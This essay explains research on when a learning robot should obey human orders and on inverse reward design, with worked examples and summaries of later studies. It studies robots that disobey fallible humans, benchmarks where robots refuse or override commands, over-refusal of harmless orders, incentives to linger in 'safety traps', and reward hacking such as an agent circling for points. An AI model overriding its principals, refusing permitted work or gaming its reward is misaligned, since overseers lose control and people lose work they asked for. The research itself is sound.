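Milli and colleagues call their general model a *supervision POMDP*. At each step H orders an action, and R sees the order and then chooses an action. As in the grid experiment, the reward is θ·φ, a weighted sum of an action's features φ. H may be noisily rational, and she doesn't use her orders to teach.

The paper then simplifies this to a repeated game with independent rounds, so R's action in one round doesn't affect the choices it faces in later ones. R therefore has no reason to experiment, and its best policy is to pick the best action for the current round. It still learns from H's orders, which it remembers.

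Two quantities describe how R behaves in a given round. Its *obedience* is the probability that it follows the order. Its *autonomy advantage*, A, is the extra reward it expects over following the order (the paper writes this as Δ):

A = E[θ·φ(R's action) − θ·φ(H's order)]

A robot that always obeys has an A of exactly 0, so R can gain something only if it sometimes disobeys.

### Why the best robot disobeys a fallible human

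Suppose H orders coffee or tea every morning. Her favourite is worth 3 to her and the other drink 1, and R starts with even odds on which she prefers. At a noise level of 2, she orders her favourite 73 percent of the time. On the first morning, her order is R's only evidence, so R obeys. If she orders coffee on the first two mornings and tea on the third, R puts the probability that she prefers coffee at 73 percent. Coffee then has an expected value of 0.73 × 3 + 0.27 × 1 = 2.46, against 1.54 for tea, so R brings coffee although she asked for tea.

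The table averages over everything H might order. If both drinks look equally good, R obeys.

| Morning | A, noise level 2 | Obedience | A, noise level 4 | Obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 3 | 0.18 | 80% | 0.12 | 76% |
| 5 | 0.29 | 76% | 0.20 | 71% |
| Long run | 0.54 | 73% | 0.76 | 62% |

This robot acts on its average estimate of θ, and Milli and colleagues prove that no other policy has a higher expected reward. The robot's choices don't affect what it learns, so acting on the average is optimal here, as it was for a robot working alone. Because the robot can always choose to obey, it never expects to do worse than a blindly obedient one. Good's theorem therefore applies in full, unlike in the off-switch game with a fallible H.

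The best robot obeys every order if and only if H is rational. If H never makes mistakes, each order rules out every θ for which another action would have been better. The ordered action is therefore best for every remaining θ, and so for their average. This matches the result of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that a robot never does worse by deferring once to a rational human. Conversely, a robot that keeps learning will eventually know θ well enough to recognise a bad order, so if it still obeys every order, H must not be giving bad ones.

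In the long run, any robot whose estimate settles on the true θ follows only the orders that are optimal. Its obedience falls to the probability that H orders the right thing, and A rises to the reward she loses through her own mistakes. A noisier H therefore leaves R more to gain, but her orders also reveal less, so R takes longer to gain it. On the fifth morning, the robot with the noisier H is still behind. (The decline in obedience is also the basis of a general objection to robots that learn, because a robot that has finished learning may have no reason left to defer.)

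Milli and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations with 10 actions, 10 features and a noise level of 2. They drew H's weights and each action's features at random from normal distributions. A rose towards its maximum while obedience fell. When H was noisier, R's advantage was larger but took longer to appear.

### Orders that a robot can never follow

Averaging over every possible θ takes too much computation in complex settings. *Maximum likelihood* takes less computation. It picks the single θ that makes H's orders most probable and ignores R's prior belief. Its estimate also settles on the true θ, so a robot using it behaves the same in the long run as one that averages. Milli and colleagues wanted to know how such a robot behaves early on, when its mistakes could be dangerous.

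A robot that estimates θ and then takes the best action for its estimate can't follow some orders. The paper's example has three actions with features (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Suppose the features are changes in music volume and light brightness, so R can turn both down, leave them alone or turn both up. These actions are worth −(θ₁ + θ₂), 0 and θ₁ + θ₂. R turns both up if the sum of the weights is positive and down if it is negative. If the sum is zero, all three actions tie. Leaving things alone is never the single best action, so R treats an order to do so as a mistake. A person who likes the room as it is can't convey this to R, because no choice of weights on these two features represents her taste.

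An order is *undominated* if some θ makes it the best action. Milli and colleagues prove that a maximum-likelihood robot follows the first order whenever it is undominated. If a θ that makes the order best is multiplied by a large number, H appears to care a great deal about the difference between that action and the others, and the probability that she would give the order approaches 1. The most likely θ is therefore one for which the order is the best action. (Larger multiples always fit slightly better, so the researchers have to cap the size of θ.) Every other robot of this type also obeys only undominated orders, so if any of them would follow the first order, the maximum-likelihood robot will too.

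The optimal robot doesn't have this property. If R starts out 90 percent sure that H prefers tea and she orders coffee at a noise level of 2, its confidence falls only to 77 percent. It therefore brings tea, while a maximum-likelihood robot would bring coffee.

### A wrong noise level

The probability of a noisily rational order depends only on θ/β, the ratio of H's weights to her noise level. If R thinks H is twice as noisy as she is, its maximum-likelihood estimate of θ doubles, which leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged. A maximum-likelihood robot therefore takes the same actions whatever noise level it assumes.

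The optimal robot weighs H's orders against its prior, and how much weight they get depends on the noise level it assumes. Its policy is therefore optimal only if its model is right. Suppose it starts 80 percent sure that H is a tea person, and she orders coffee twice. With the correct noise level of 2, its belief that she is a coffee person rises to 65 percent and it serves coffee. If it wrongly assumes a noise level of 4, that belief reaches only 40 percent and it serves tea.

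Later theory confirms this tolerance but finds a limit to it. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) reports that inverse reinforcement learning with a noisily rational human tolerates any error in the noise level but none in the discount factor. This limit doesn't appear in the repeated game because no action there has later consequences, so discounting doesn't matter. A robot whose actions do have later consequences needs to be right about how much H discounts the future.

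### Missing and extra features

A wrong list of features does much more damage. Milli and colleagues kept H's true weights on 10 features and varied the number R used, up to 20. When the list included extra, irrelevant features, a maximum-likelihood robot was more obedient than with the correct list, and A still rose to its maximum. When features were missing, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and A could fall below zero, meaning R would have done better to obey blindly.

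An example with two features shows how this happens. H gains 1 from each unit of strength in a drink and loses 2 from each unit of milk. R's model has a feature for strength but none for milk.

| Drink | Strength | Milk | Value to H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small black coffee | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Large latte | 3 | 2 | −1 |

H never makes mistakes and orders the small coffee every morning. R can explain her orders only by how much she likes strength. Someone indifferent to strength would order drinks with an average strength of 1.67, and H's coffee has a strength of 2, so R concludes that she mildly likes strong drinks. R therefore brings her the latte, the strongest drink. Each morning she gets −1 instead of 2, so A is −3. More orders don't help, because each one supports the same wrong conclusion.

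If R has a feature for milk, weights of 1 and −2 explain the order perfectly, and R obeys. Suppose instead that H doesn't mind milk and ordered the small coffee by mistake. The latte is worth 3 to her, and a robot with only the strength feature would have been right to bring it. The robot with the extra feature infers from her mistaken order that she dislikes milk, and it obeys until later orders correct that inference. Extra features make R more obedient because they let it explain more orders, including mistaken ones.

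Milli and colleagues conclude that too many features are far better than too few, which is true in their simulations, where the irrelevant features are random and unrelated to the real ones. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied robots that learn from comparisons between pairs of movements, with irrelevant features that were correlated with success in the training data. In a task where a robot arm reaches for a target, the learned reward ranked new pairs correctly 97 percent of the time. Yet a robot trained on that reward succeeded in only 10 percent of attempts, compared with 83 percent for one trained on the true reward. Performance worsened almost linearly as more irrelevant features were included. A designer who adds features therefore also has to add varied experience, so that R can learn which features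 matter.

### A trial period

A robot can check its list of features before relying on it. Milli and colleagues have R obey every order for the first ten rounds. For each order, R finds the most likely θ for that order alone and checks whether this θ would have led it to do what H asked. If the features are right, nearly every order should pass. (The paper says that this holds if "undominated" orders are rare, but the argument requires *dominated* ones to be rare.) If too many orders fail, R concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying indefinitely. Otherwise, it starts to use its own judgement.

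In the milk example, the robot that knows only about strength fails the check on all ten orders, because a drink of middling strength can never be its best choice. It therefore keeps obeying, and H gets the coffee she ordered. In the simulations, robots with missing features earned more with the check than without it, and robots with the full list of features did equally well either way.

The check can miss smaller gaps. With two features, each of the three drinks can be the best for some θ. In general, with k features, each of k + 1 randomly drawn actions can be the best for some θ. The simulations had ten actions, so a robot with nine of the ten features would pass every time. Missing one random feature in ten may do little harm, but in the drinks example, missing the feature for milk is enough to make H ill.

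The check also depends on what H has to choose from. Suppose only the small coffee and the large latte are available for the first ten mornings. H orders the coffee each time, R infers from each order that she likes weak drinks, and R passes the check with a perfect score. On the eleventh morning the choice is between the small coffee and a decaffeinated latte, with strength 0 and milk 2. H orders the coffee again, but R, now convinced she likes weak drinks, brings the latte, which is worth −4 to her. Each order makes sense to R by itself. Only comparing the orders would show that something is missing, and the check doesn't do that.

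*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) introduced a test that uses more of the available evidence. R is a robot arm carrying a cup, and H pushes it to correct its path. She wants the cup further from her body, but R has a feature only for the cup's distance to the table. An ordinary learner notices that her push also changed the height and concludes that she wants the cup lower. R instead works out the easiest push that would have produced the same change in height and compares it with hers. Pushing mostly sideways is a very inefficient way to lower a cup, so if H did that, she probably wanted something else, and R learns little or nothing from the push. In recordings of 12 people, pushes about a feature R knew were significantly more efficient by this measure than pushes about one it didn't.

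*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020), a longer study, points out a difficulty that also applies to the advice to add features. The richer R's model is, the more easily R can find some explanation for anything H does, and R may mistake a missing feature for slight noise. R then needs many varied inputs before it can tell that nothing in its model explains them all.

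*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) represents what H wants as a changing set of goals in plain language, instead of a list fixed in advance. A shopper may begin with "buy cake ingredients" and add "no dairy" after a question. A language model proposes goals, drops unlikely ones and ranks the rest. In shopping, household and coding tasks, mostly with simulated users, assistants that tracked goals this way matched users' wishes better than assistants that didn't. Ma and colleagues don't claim that the method is optimal or that its estimates converge, so the guarantees of the 2017 paper don't apply to it.

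### What erring on the side of obedience costs

Milli and colleagues recommend that robots eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but "err on the side of obedience" while their models are unreliable. In practice, this means a robot should use maximum likelihood, include plenty of features in its model, and obey every order at first.

In the drinks examples, ten mornings of plain obedience at a noise level of 2 lose about 2.5 in total compared with the best robot, which is less than the value of one cup of coffee to a coffee person. Obeying forever loses about 0.54 every morning once R could have known her taste. A robot that trusts a model without milk in it loses 3 every morning. A short period of obedience therefore loses little and protects against the larger loss from a wrong model, at least when no single order can do great harm. Milli and colleagues' example of a bad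 order is a child who accidentally switches a self-driving car to manual control, and a car still in its initial period of obedience would obey the child.

Too much obedience can make language models worse at repairing code. Jaiswal, Divy and colleagues (2026), in *Obey, Diverge, Collapse*, gave five models faulty Python programs, each with a confident but wrong explanation of the bug. The models overwhelmingly recognised the explanation as wrong when asked to judge it, but followed it when asked to repair the program. The three open-source models did worse with the wrong explanation than with none. In a follow-up on programs already damaged by these repairs, the researchers gave the models a new wrong instruction at each of five steps, along with a failing test. The models were no more likely to resist at the fifth step than at the first.

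In terms of the 2017 model, these systems have evidence that the order is bad but don't use it when they choose an action. Jaiswal and colleagues ran the models with little or no extended reasoning. In a test on a smaller sample, more reasoning did not improve repairs, partly because several models used up their output limit before writing any code.

### Refusing, asking and offering something else

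When Milli and colleagues' robot disagrees with H's order, it does something else. It can't ask whether she meant the order or tell her why it disagrees. By contrast, the robot in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sometimes asks for confirmation because a command might be a mistake. The paper derives this behavior from a noisily rational model of people.

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) introduces a benchmark for such choices, the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym. A simulated person gives a robot commands, some of them dangerous, and the robot sees only a noisy estimate of the risk. It can comply, ask for clarification, propose an alternative or refuse. It can refuse plainly, with an explanation, with an explanation that shows concern, or with an explanation and a safer suggestion. Asking for clarification halves the noise in the estimate. The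 reward puts safety first, then progress on the task, then social effects such as trust.

To model those social effects, Kuzmenko and Shvai asked 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, to rate a robot's responses to ten risky requests, such as lifting a crate above its rated capacity. On a scale from 1 to 7, average trust was 2.84 when the robot complied, 6.11 when it refused with concern and 6.20 when it refused and suggested an alternative.

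A robot that always complied caused harm on 70.2 percent of the risky commands. One that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed threshold caused harm on 25.8 percent. Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained four robots with versions of PPO. They tested these robots with the kinds of people used in training and, as a stress test, with unfamiliar people and altered conditions.

| Training method | Harm on risky commands, familiar / stress | Refusals per episode, familiar / stress | Trust (0 to 1), familiar / stress |
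|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.7% / 9.9% | 14.2 / 27.9 | 0.94 / 0.46 |
| With memory | 1.9% / 11.4% | 16.6 / 25.5 | 0.97 / 0.56 |
| Risky actions blocked | 1.3% / 8.3% | 15.6 / 31.2 | 0.99 / 0.58 |
| Limit on violations | 1.5% / 8.9% | 16.9 / 30.1 | 0.97 / 0.46 |

Under stress, the robots refused far more often and still caused several times as much harm. When the standard robot could not ask or propose alternatives, harm rose from 1.7 to 5.0 percent with familiar people, and its refusals matched the actually risky commands much less closely.

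The trust figures come from a simulation, and every request in the survey was clearly dangerous. No participant rated a robot that refused a harmless order, so the survey can't show how much trust a robot loses by wrongly refusing, which is the error Milli and colleagues worried about most. The benchmark is also based on the physical risk of orders, whereas the 2017 robot has to work out what H wants.

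A guide dog that refuses to lead its handler into traffic is the standard example of disobedience based on risk. Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes how a robot could do the same. It would infer the plan behind an order and check it against standing goals such as the handler's safety. If they conflict, the robot would suggest another plan, ask a question or override the order. Hornig and Mirsky (2026), in *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, model this as a game in which the robot sees hazards that the human can't. The robot earns 1 for blocking a harmful order and loses 1 for blocking a harmless one. Its best policy is to block only harmful orders, and the human reaches her goal if a safe path exists.

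The game also contains what Hornig and Mirsky call *safety traps*, situations from which no safe action leads to the goal. In a trap, the human keeps giving orders, some of them harmful, and the robot keeps earning points by blocking them, so it prefers being in a trap to finishing the task. Milli and colleagues' robot has no such incentive, because its reward is H's reward and blocking an order earns nothing in itself.

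Neither model gives H a way to insist. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine should give reasons whenever it refuses and that people should be able to overrule some refusals. A user could overrule a refusal by accepting a risk to herself, but not by imposing one on bystanders. She could also overrule a refusal made on legal or ethical grounds if she understood the violation and accepted liability for it. That last rule runs into difficulty with one of the paper's own examples, in which an assistant refuses to send phishing emails because it would be wrong. A fraudster would gladly accept liability to make it send them. Whether an override protects people depends on who gives the order, and in the 2017 model the person giving it is always the one whose interests R serves.

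## Inverse reward design: treating a written reward as evidence

An engineer usually controls a robot by writing a reward function, changing it until the robot behaves well in tests, and then sending the robot somewhere new. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to drive to a target. Its designer, H, expects only dirt and grass, so her reward function favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass. When the robot comes across lava, her reward function gives the lava an arbitrary score, and the robot may drive straight in.

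Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that R treat the reward function H wrote, the *proxy reward*, as evidence about her *true reward*. The proxy shows R how she wanted it to behave in the places where she tested it, but it is weak evidence about anything those places didn't contain. They compare this inference with how people interpret speech. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all would have said so. R similarly considers what else H could have written, but it draws no conclusion from her silence about lava, because mentioning lava would have made no difference in her tests.

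On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described inverse reward design as a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning game with two turns. H sees a training environment and writes a proxy reward. R then goes to a new environment that H couldn't foresee and tries to earn as much true reward as possible.

In his thesis, Hadfield-Menell gives a reason for H to communicate through a reward function rather than in some other way, even if R won't take it literally. A robot that acts on its estimate of θ can never follow some orders, such as the one to leave the music and lights alone. A proxy reward function avoids this problem because the behaviour it specifies is always best for at least one reward function, the proxy itself. In practice, nobody can steer a robot arm with seven joints by commanding each motor, but people can give it a series of points to reach, and each point works like a small reward function.

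### Inferring the true reward

Satinder Singh and colleagues had earlier defined the *reward design problem*, in which a designer chooses a proxy that will make a robot earn a high true reward. They were interested in robots with limited abilities, which may do better with a reward function that differs from the true one. In the 2017 paper, the designer has limited abilities instead. R then faces the problem of *inverse reward design*, in which it knows the proxy and has to infer the true reward.

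| Element | Meaning | Does R know it? |
|---|---|---|
| True reward | What H wants | No |
| Training environment | A Markov decision process without a reward function | Yes |
| Possible proxies | The reward functions H could have written | Yes |
| Robot model | How a robot behaves in training under each proxy | Yes |
| Chosen proxy | What H wrote | Yes |

Both rewards are weighted sums of features. Let θ be the true weights and θ̃ the weights H wrote. Let φ̃ be the feature counts a robot would collect, on average, if it used θ̃ in the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that

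P(θ̃ | θ) ∝ exp(κ × θ·φ̃)

so a proxy is more likely the more true reward it produces in training. The designer reliability κ, which the paper writes as β, measures how good H is at choosing proxies. At 0 she picks at random, and at high values she nearly always picks one of the best.

Suppose the training map has two routes to the target, a path of 4 dirt squares and a short cut over 2 grass squares. H values each dirt square at −1, and R thinks she is equally likely to value grass at −1 or −3. She has to write one of these two numbers and writes −3, so the robot takes the path. That is worth −4 to her in either case, because the path has no grass. The short cut is worth −6 if grass is really worth −3 to her, and −2 if it is worth −1. With κ at 1, the probability that she would write −3 is

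e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁶) ≈ 0.88 if grass is worth −3

e⁻⁴ / (e⁻⁴ + e⁻²) ≈ 0.12 if grass is worth −1

R's belief that grass is worth −3 therefore rises from 50 to 88 percent. If κ were 0.25, it would rise only to 62 percent.

In general, the posterior is

P(θ | θ̃) ∝ P(θ) × exp(κ × θ·φ̃) / Z(θ)

where the normalizing constant Z(θ) adds up exp(κ × θ·φ) over every proxy H might have written, with φ the feature counts that proxy would produce. In the grass example, the numerator is e⁻⁴ for both values of grass, so everything R learned came from Z. R has to compare what H wrote with what else she could have written, and this comparison is the expensive part. For each possible proxy, R must solve a planning problem to find out how a robot would have behaved. With only four weights and 21 possible values for each, there are 194,481 proxies. Z also differs between candidates for θ, so it doesn't cancel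 out when R compares them.

### Two approximations

One approximation uses a random sample of N proxies. R solves the planning problem for each of them once and reuses the resulting feature counts φᵢ for every candidate θ. It also adds a term for a robot that uses θ itself:

Ẑ(θ) = exp(κ × θ·φ_θ) + Σᵢ exp(κ × θ·φᵢ)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this extra term helped, and the thesis suggests why. The largest term in a sum of exponentials is a fair approximation to the whole sum, and no term can be larger than the extra one, because it comes from the behaviour that earns the most under θ. Suppose the sample for the grass example contains only the proxy −3. Without the extra term, R would conclude that someone who values grass at −1 was certain to write −3.

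The preprint leaves out the exponential in the first term, but the equation in the thesis is correct. Without the exponential, Ẑ for a grass value of −1 in this example would be −2 + e⁻⁴, or about −1.98, and the probability would be negative.

The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over paths:

Z(θ) = (Σ over paths of exp(θ·φ(path)))^κ

This turns the posterior into that of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the method R used in the grid experiment on teaching. R works out how the proxy would have made it behave in training, imagines that H demonstrated this behaviour κ times, and infers her reward from those demonstrations. In the grass example, one imaginary demonstration gives odds of about 7.4 to 1 that grass is worth −3, and two give about 55 to 1. The more R trusts its designer, the more demonstrations it imagines. (One of the conference's reviewers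 found the derivation confusing.)

### Crossing the lava

Now suppose R also needs a weight for lava and assigns equal probability to −10, 0 and +10. No route on the training map crosses lava, so the lava weight changes neither the numerator nor Z, and all three values stay equally likely. This would be true whatever lava weight H had put in her proxy, because the robot would have behaved the same way in her tests.

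The new map has a direct route over 2 dirt squares and 1 lava square, and a detour over 6 dirt squares.

| Lava weight | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −12 | −6 |
| 0 | −2 | −6 |
| +10 | 8 | −6 |
| Average | −2 | −6 |
| Worst case | −12 | −6 |

A robot that maximizes expected reward drives through the lava. Because it can't learn about lava before it chooses, it acts just like a robot that takes a lava weight of 0 literally. Hadfield-Menell pointed out on AXRP that this choice is reasonable given the robot's beliefs, since as far as it knows, the lava could just as well be a magic carpet that carries it to the target.

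A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour. The inference alone doesn't keep the robot out of the lava, but the cautious rule doesn't work without it. A cautious robot that took the proxy literally would consider only one reward function and would also cross.

This rule departs from the three earlier papers because it makes R give up expected reward. Under R's own beliefs, the detour loses 4 on average, and it loses 14 if lava is worth +10. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit and note that their robot would also avoid an unexpected giant pot of gold.

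On AXRP, Hadfield-Menell defended the cautious rule as a substitute for a better prior. The paper uses a bell curve, under which very good surprises are as likely as very bad ones. He called that choice lazy, because unforeseen failures can be catastrophic. If R thought −30, 0 and +10 were equally likely, the direct route would be worth about −8.7 on average, and a robot that maximized expected reward would also take the detour. Worst-case planning has a similar effect, but the designer doesn't have to specify how bad surprises tend to be.

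It leaves open, however, how cautious R should be. R considers only the worst reward function in a sample from its posterior, so a larger sample makes it more cautious. If R gives lava a 1 percent chance of being deadly, a sample of 10 will include that possibility about 10 percent of the time, and a sample of 100 about 63 percent of the time. The thesis relates the rule to *Value-at-Risk*, a measure from finance based on a low percentile of the possible outcomes.

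R wouldn't need a special rule if it could ask H about lava before choosing a route. It would take the detour if lava was worth −10 and the direct route otherwise, for an expected reward of 0 instead of −2. A robot in the off-switch game waits for a rational human for the same reason. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected such follow-up questions to be key to handling faulty reward functions.

The method also depends on R knowing what the training environment contained. Suppose H wrote a lava weight of 0, and R wrongly believes that she tested R on the map with the lava. That proxy would have sent R through the lava, so H would almost never have chosen it if lava were worth −10 to her. With κ at 1, the probability R assigns to −10 falls from 33 percent to about 0.1 percent. R's sample will then probably contain no reward function that penalizes lava, and even the cautious robot will cross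 it.

### Why the worst case needs a reference point

Hadfield-Menell discovered a technical problem with worst-case planning when his first attempt failed completely. Adding the same amount to the reward of every path never changes which path is best, so the robot can't tell from H's proxy where zero is on her scale. This doesn't affect a robot that maximizes expected reward, but one that compares worst cases can reverse its decision when the zero moves. In the lava example, the direct route's reward minus the detour's is −6, 4 or 14, depending on the lava weight.

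| Lava weight | Direct route, with the detour set to 0 | Detour, with the direct route set to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −6 | 6 |
| 0 | 4 | −4 |
| +10 | 14 | −14 |
| Worst case | −6 | −14 |

With the detour set to 0, the worst case for the direct route is −6, so R takes the detour. With the direct route set to 0 instead, the worst case for the detour is −14, so R crosses the lava, even though H's preferences are the same in both columns.

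The designer therefore has to choose a reference point, a state or behaviour that gets the same value under every candidate reward function. This choice determines what R does when it is very unsure. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three:

- **The starting state.** R tends to stay where it is.
- **The average feature counts from training.** R tries to behave as it would have in training.
- **The other available paths.** R looks for a path that compares fairly well with the alternatives under every candidate.

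The training average worked best, probably because the test maps were so similar to the training maps that R could usually find a familiar kind of route. "Inverse Reward Design" predicts that the best choice will vary with the situation. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that a designer who wants R to act differently when it doesn't know what to do has to specify what R should do in that case. R can't infer this from the proxy.

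They also compared two ways of finding the worst case. R can use the single reward function that is worst for a whole path, or the worst one at each step. Suppose there are two unfamiliar terrains, lava and ice, and R's sample contains only two reward functions. One values lava at −10 and ice at +10, and the other reverses these values. A path that crosses one square of each is worth 0 under both functions, so it looks harmless when R evaluates the whole path. When R evaluates each step separately, it counts −10 for the lava and −10 for the ice. This is more pessimistic, but it protects R if both terrains are bad, a possibility its small sample left out. The step-by-step method was substantially more robust in the comparison, and the researchers think this is because it makes up for gaps in the sample.

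### The Lavaland experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in *Lavaland*, a grid on which a robot moves in four directions towards a target. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 5 percent lava, 66.5 percent dirt and 28.5 percent grass. The researchers compared how often R and a literal robot, which maximized the proxy, entered lava squares.

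In the *side effects* version, the robot could identify every terrain, including lava, but the training maps gave no information about the lava weight. The *reward hacking* version modeled a reward that a robot can exploit, such as the points in a boat-racing game, which one AI system collected by going in circles instead of finishing the race. The robot had two sensors, which always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor read lava as the target and the other read it as grass. Suppose the target is worth 1 and grass −0.2. A proxy based on the first sensor assigns a lava square 1, but a reward function based on the second, which would have worked equally well in training, assigns it −0.2. The robot therefore prefers the real target, which is worth 1 under both reward functions.

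In two harder versions, the robot saw no terrain labels, only 50 numbers for each square, drawn from a different distribution for each terrain. H intended rewards of 1 for the target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In one version, she fitted a linear reward function to 1,000 examples of the three familiar terrains. In the other, she trained a classifier to recognise those terrains and attached a reward to each.

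| Version | What the robot observes | Result for R |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Terrain type | Reliably avoided lava |
| Reward hacking | Readings from two sensors | Reliably avoided false targets |
| Hidden terrain, fitted reward | 50 numbers per square | Much the same as in the simple versions |
| Hidden terrain, classifier | 50 numbers per square | Clearly worse, as for the literal robot |

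The classifier had to assign every lava square to one of three familiar terrains, and there was a fair chance that it would label at least one square a target, which attracted the literal robot. R did worse because its inference assumed a reward that was linear in the 50 numbers. The behaviour it had to explain came from a robot that planned with the classifier's labels, which are not a linear function of those numbers, so R had to find a linear reward that roughly matched this behaviour and also work out how uncertain that reward was.

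Lavaland shows that a robot can avoid a danger its designer forgot, even if the robot has no feature for that danger. But the experiment has several weaknesses. The researchers counted only visits to lava, so a robot that never moved would have had a perfect score. They didn't test a robot that used the inference and then maximized expected reward, so the results don't separate the effects of the inference and the cautious planning. They had also chosen the robot's planning method by comparing six combinations on the same two simple kinds of problem.

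Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name further limits. The true reward has to be close to one R considers possible, and R considers only linear rewards. If R saw each square as a mixture of red, green and blue, probably no weighted sum of the three would match what H wants. R also has to solve many planning problems exactly, which is impractical in complex environments. The model of H assumes her errors are independent, whereas real designers may make the same kind of mistake repeatedly.

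### One reward function per environment

Hadfield-Menell's thesis includes studies with people who designed rewards for several environments. Each person could write a single reward function that worked in all of them, or a separate one for each. In the second case, R combines the evidence by multiplying the probabilities of the proxies:

P(θ | all proxies) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(θ̃ₙ | θ)

where θ̃ₙ is the proxy for the nth environment.

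Thirty people recruited online saw five grid maps, none of which contained all the terrain types. They moved sliders until a robot followed a path the researchers had marked. Designing a separate reward function for each map took significantly less time than designing a single one for all five, and the robot lost significantly less reward on 100 new maps. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the ease of using separate functions at 5.5 on average, compared with 2.4 for a single function. A study in which 60 people designed rewards for a robot arm had similar results.

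The robots in these studies planned with the average of their posterior, so the benefit did not come from caution. On the grid maps, inference also improved the results of people who had written a single reward function for all five. This is the best evidence that inference itself helps, though only when the training maps together cover what matters. The participants were also copying a path they could see, which is easier than working out what they want.

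The assumption that errors are independent matters more when the probabilities are multiplied. Suppose H wrongly writes −3 for grass on five maps like the earlier one, for the same reason each time. With κ at 1, R treats these as five independent pieces of evidence and reaches odds of about 22,000 to 1 in favour of the wrong value.

### Asking about behaviour that isn't the best

R can also learn more from H by asking her questions. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) start from the observation that a finished proxy contains information only about the best behaviour in training. In their example, a designer named Alice has an assistant that books flights. She would pay $5 extra to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid an overnight flight. She adjusts the reward function until the assistant picks a $7 non-stop flight, the right choice. She never notices that she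 forgot to penalize overnight flights, and the assistant later books one.

Mindermann and colleagues have R ask Alice to choose between a few reward functions. For example, one would make the assistant pick a $6 overnight flight, and another would make it pick an $8 daytime flight. Both flights are worse for her than the $7 one, but her choice of the $8 flight shows R that she dislikes flying overnight. With five possible reward functions, a perfectly rational designer who picks the best one can give only 5 different answers, but by comparing them in pairs she can give any of 120 rankings.

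R chooses the question with the highest expected *information gain*:

H[answer] − E[H[answer | true reward]]

H[·] is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term favours questions whose answers R can't predict. The second rules out questions that Alice would find hard to answer, because her answers would be mostly noise. R can also ask her to set the weight of a single feature while the others stay fixed.

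In tests with 20 features and a simulated designer, even randomly chosen small questions did better than the original method after about five answers. Carefully chosen questions did better still. R could also learn a complicated reward by asking only about simple, linear reward functions, because it learns from the behaviour each one produces. But when R wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, it became confident but performed badly.

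These questions would not have protected the robot in Lavaland. R asks how reward functions would behave in the training environment, which has no lava, so it can't learn anything about lava from the answers. R also planned with its average estimate, so it would have driven through the lava. Mindermann and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't learn the weight of a feature missing from training, and suggest that R could help design the training environments.

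### Learning after deployment

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) lets R ask questions about the environments it meets after deployment. R collects these environments in batches and chooses one question for each batch. The human answers the question separately for each environment, because the best of several reward functions may differ between environments. R carries its updated belief forward to the next batch and plans cautiously until it has learned enough.

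In simulations on a 12 × 12 grid, the earlier method came close to the best possible performance after about 50 questions in a single environment, but never fully identified the true reward. With batches of 5 environments, R identified it after 15 to 30 answers, and with batches of 10, after about 10 answers. When each batch introduced new features, R needed about 40 answers. R therefore learned more from different environments than from repeated questions about the same one. But R's model included the new features from the start, so the test doesn't show that R can cope with something it cannot represent.

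Liampas compared worst-case planning, using 10 or 100 sampled reward functions, with a rule that subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward. Subtracting the variance once worked best. When R was still very unsure about new features, cautious planning reduced the variance of its reward by almost half, mainly because it tended to keep the robot near its starting point. Liampas calls this problem *blindness to success*. Cautious robots began to earn good rewards at about the same time as robots that ignored risk, when R had nearly finished learning.

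A variance penalty can also lead to strange choices. In the lava example, the direct route has an average value of −2 and a variance of about 67, so its score is about −69. R would therefore choose a certain loss of 60 over a route that can lose at most 12. Liampas similarly warns that large penalties could make R choose an action it knows is harmful over a good one whose value is uncertain. Worst-case planning avoids this flaw because it would score the direct route at −12.

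### Learned rewards and language models

The rewards that language models learn from in RLHF are also proxies. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly describes an agent that doesn't know the true reward and optimizes an approximation of it. The paper assumes that, for a given true reward, this approximation doesn't depend on the agent's environment. In inverse reward design, the proxy does depend on the training environment, and R uses that dependence to work out which parts of the proxy it can trust.

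Developers can also train several reward models and combine their scores, which is called *reward ensembling*. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) calculates how much true reward a language model loses when its developers optimize a proxy, and explains theoretically why ensembling reduces reward hacking. An ensemble resembles the sample of reward functions that R draws from its posterior. Averaging the scores tends to cancel errors that differ between the reward models, but leaves the errors they share. Using the lowest score instead makes the language model avoid answers on which the reward models disagree, much as R avoids lava. But reward models trained on similar data may agree by accident about something that none of them has seen. Inverse reward design is meant to find every reward function that would have worked equally well in training, including those that penalize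 lava.

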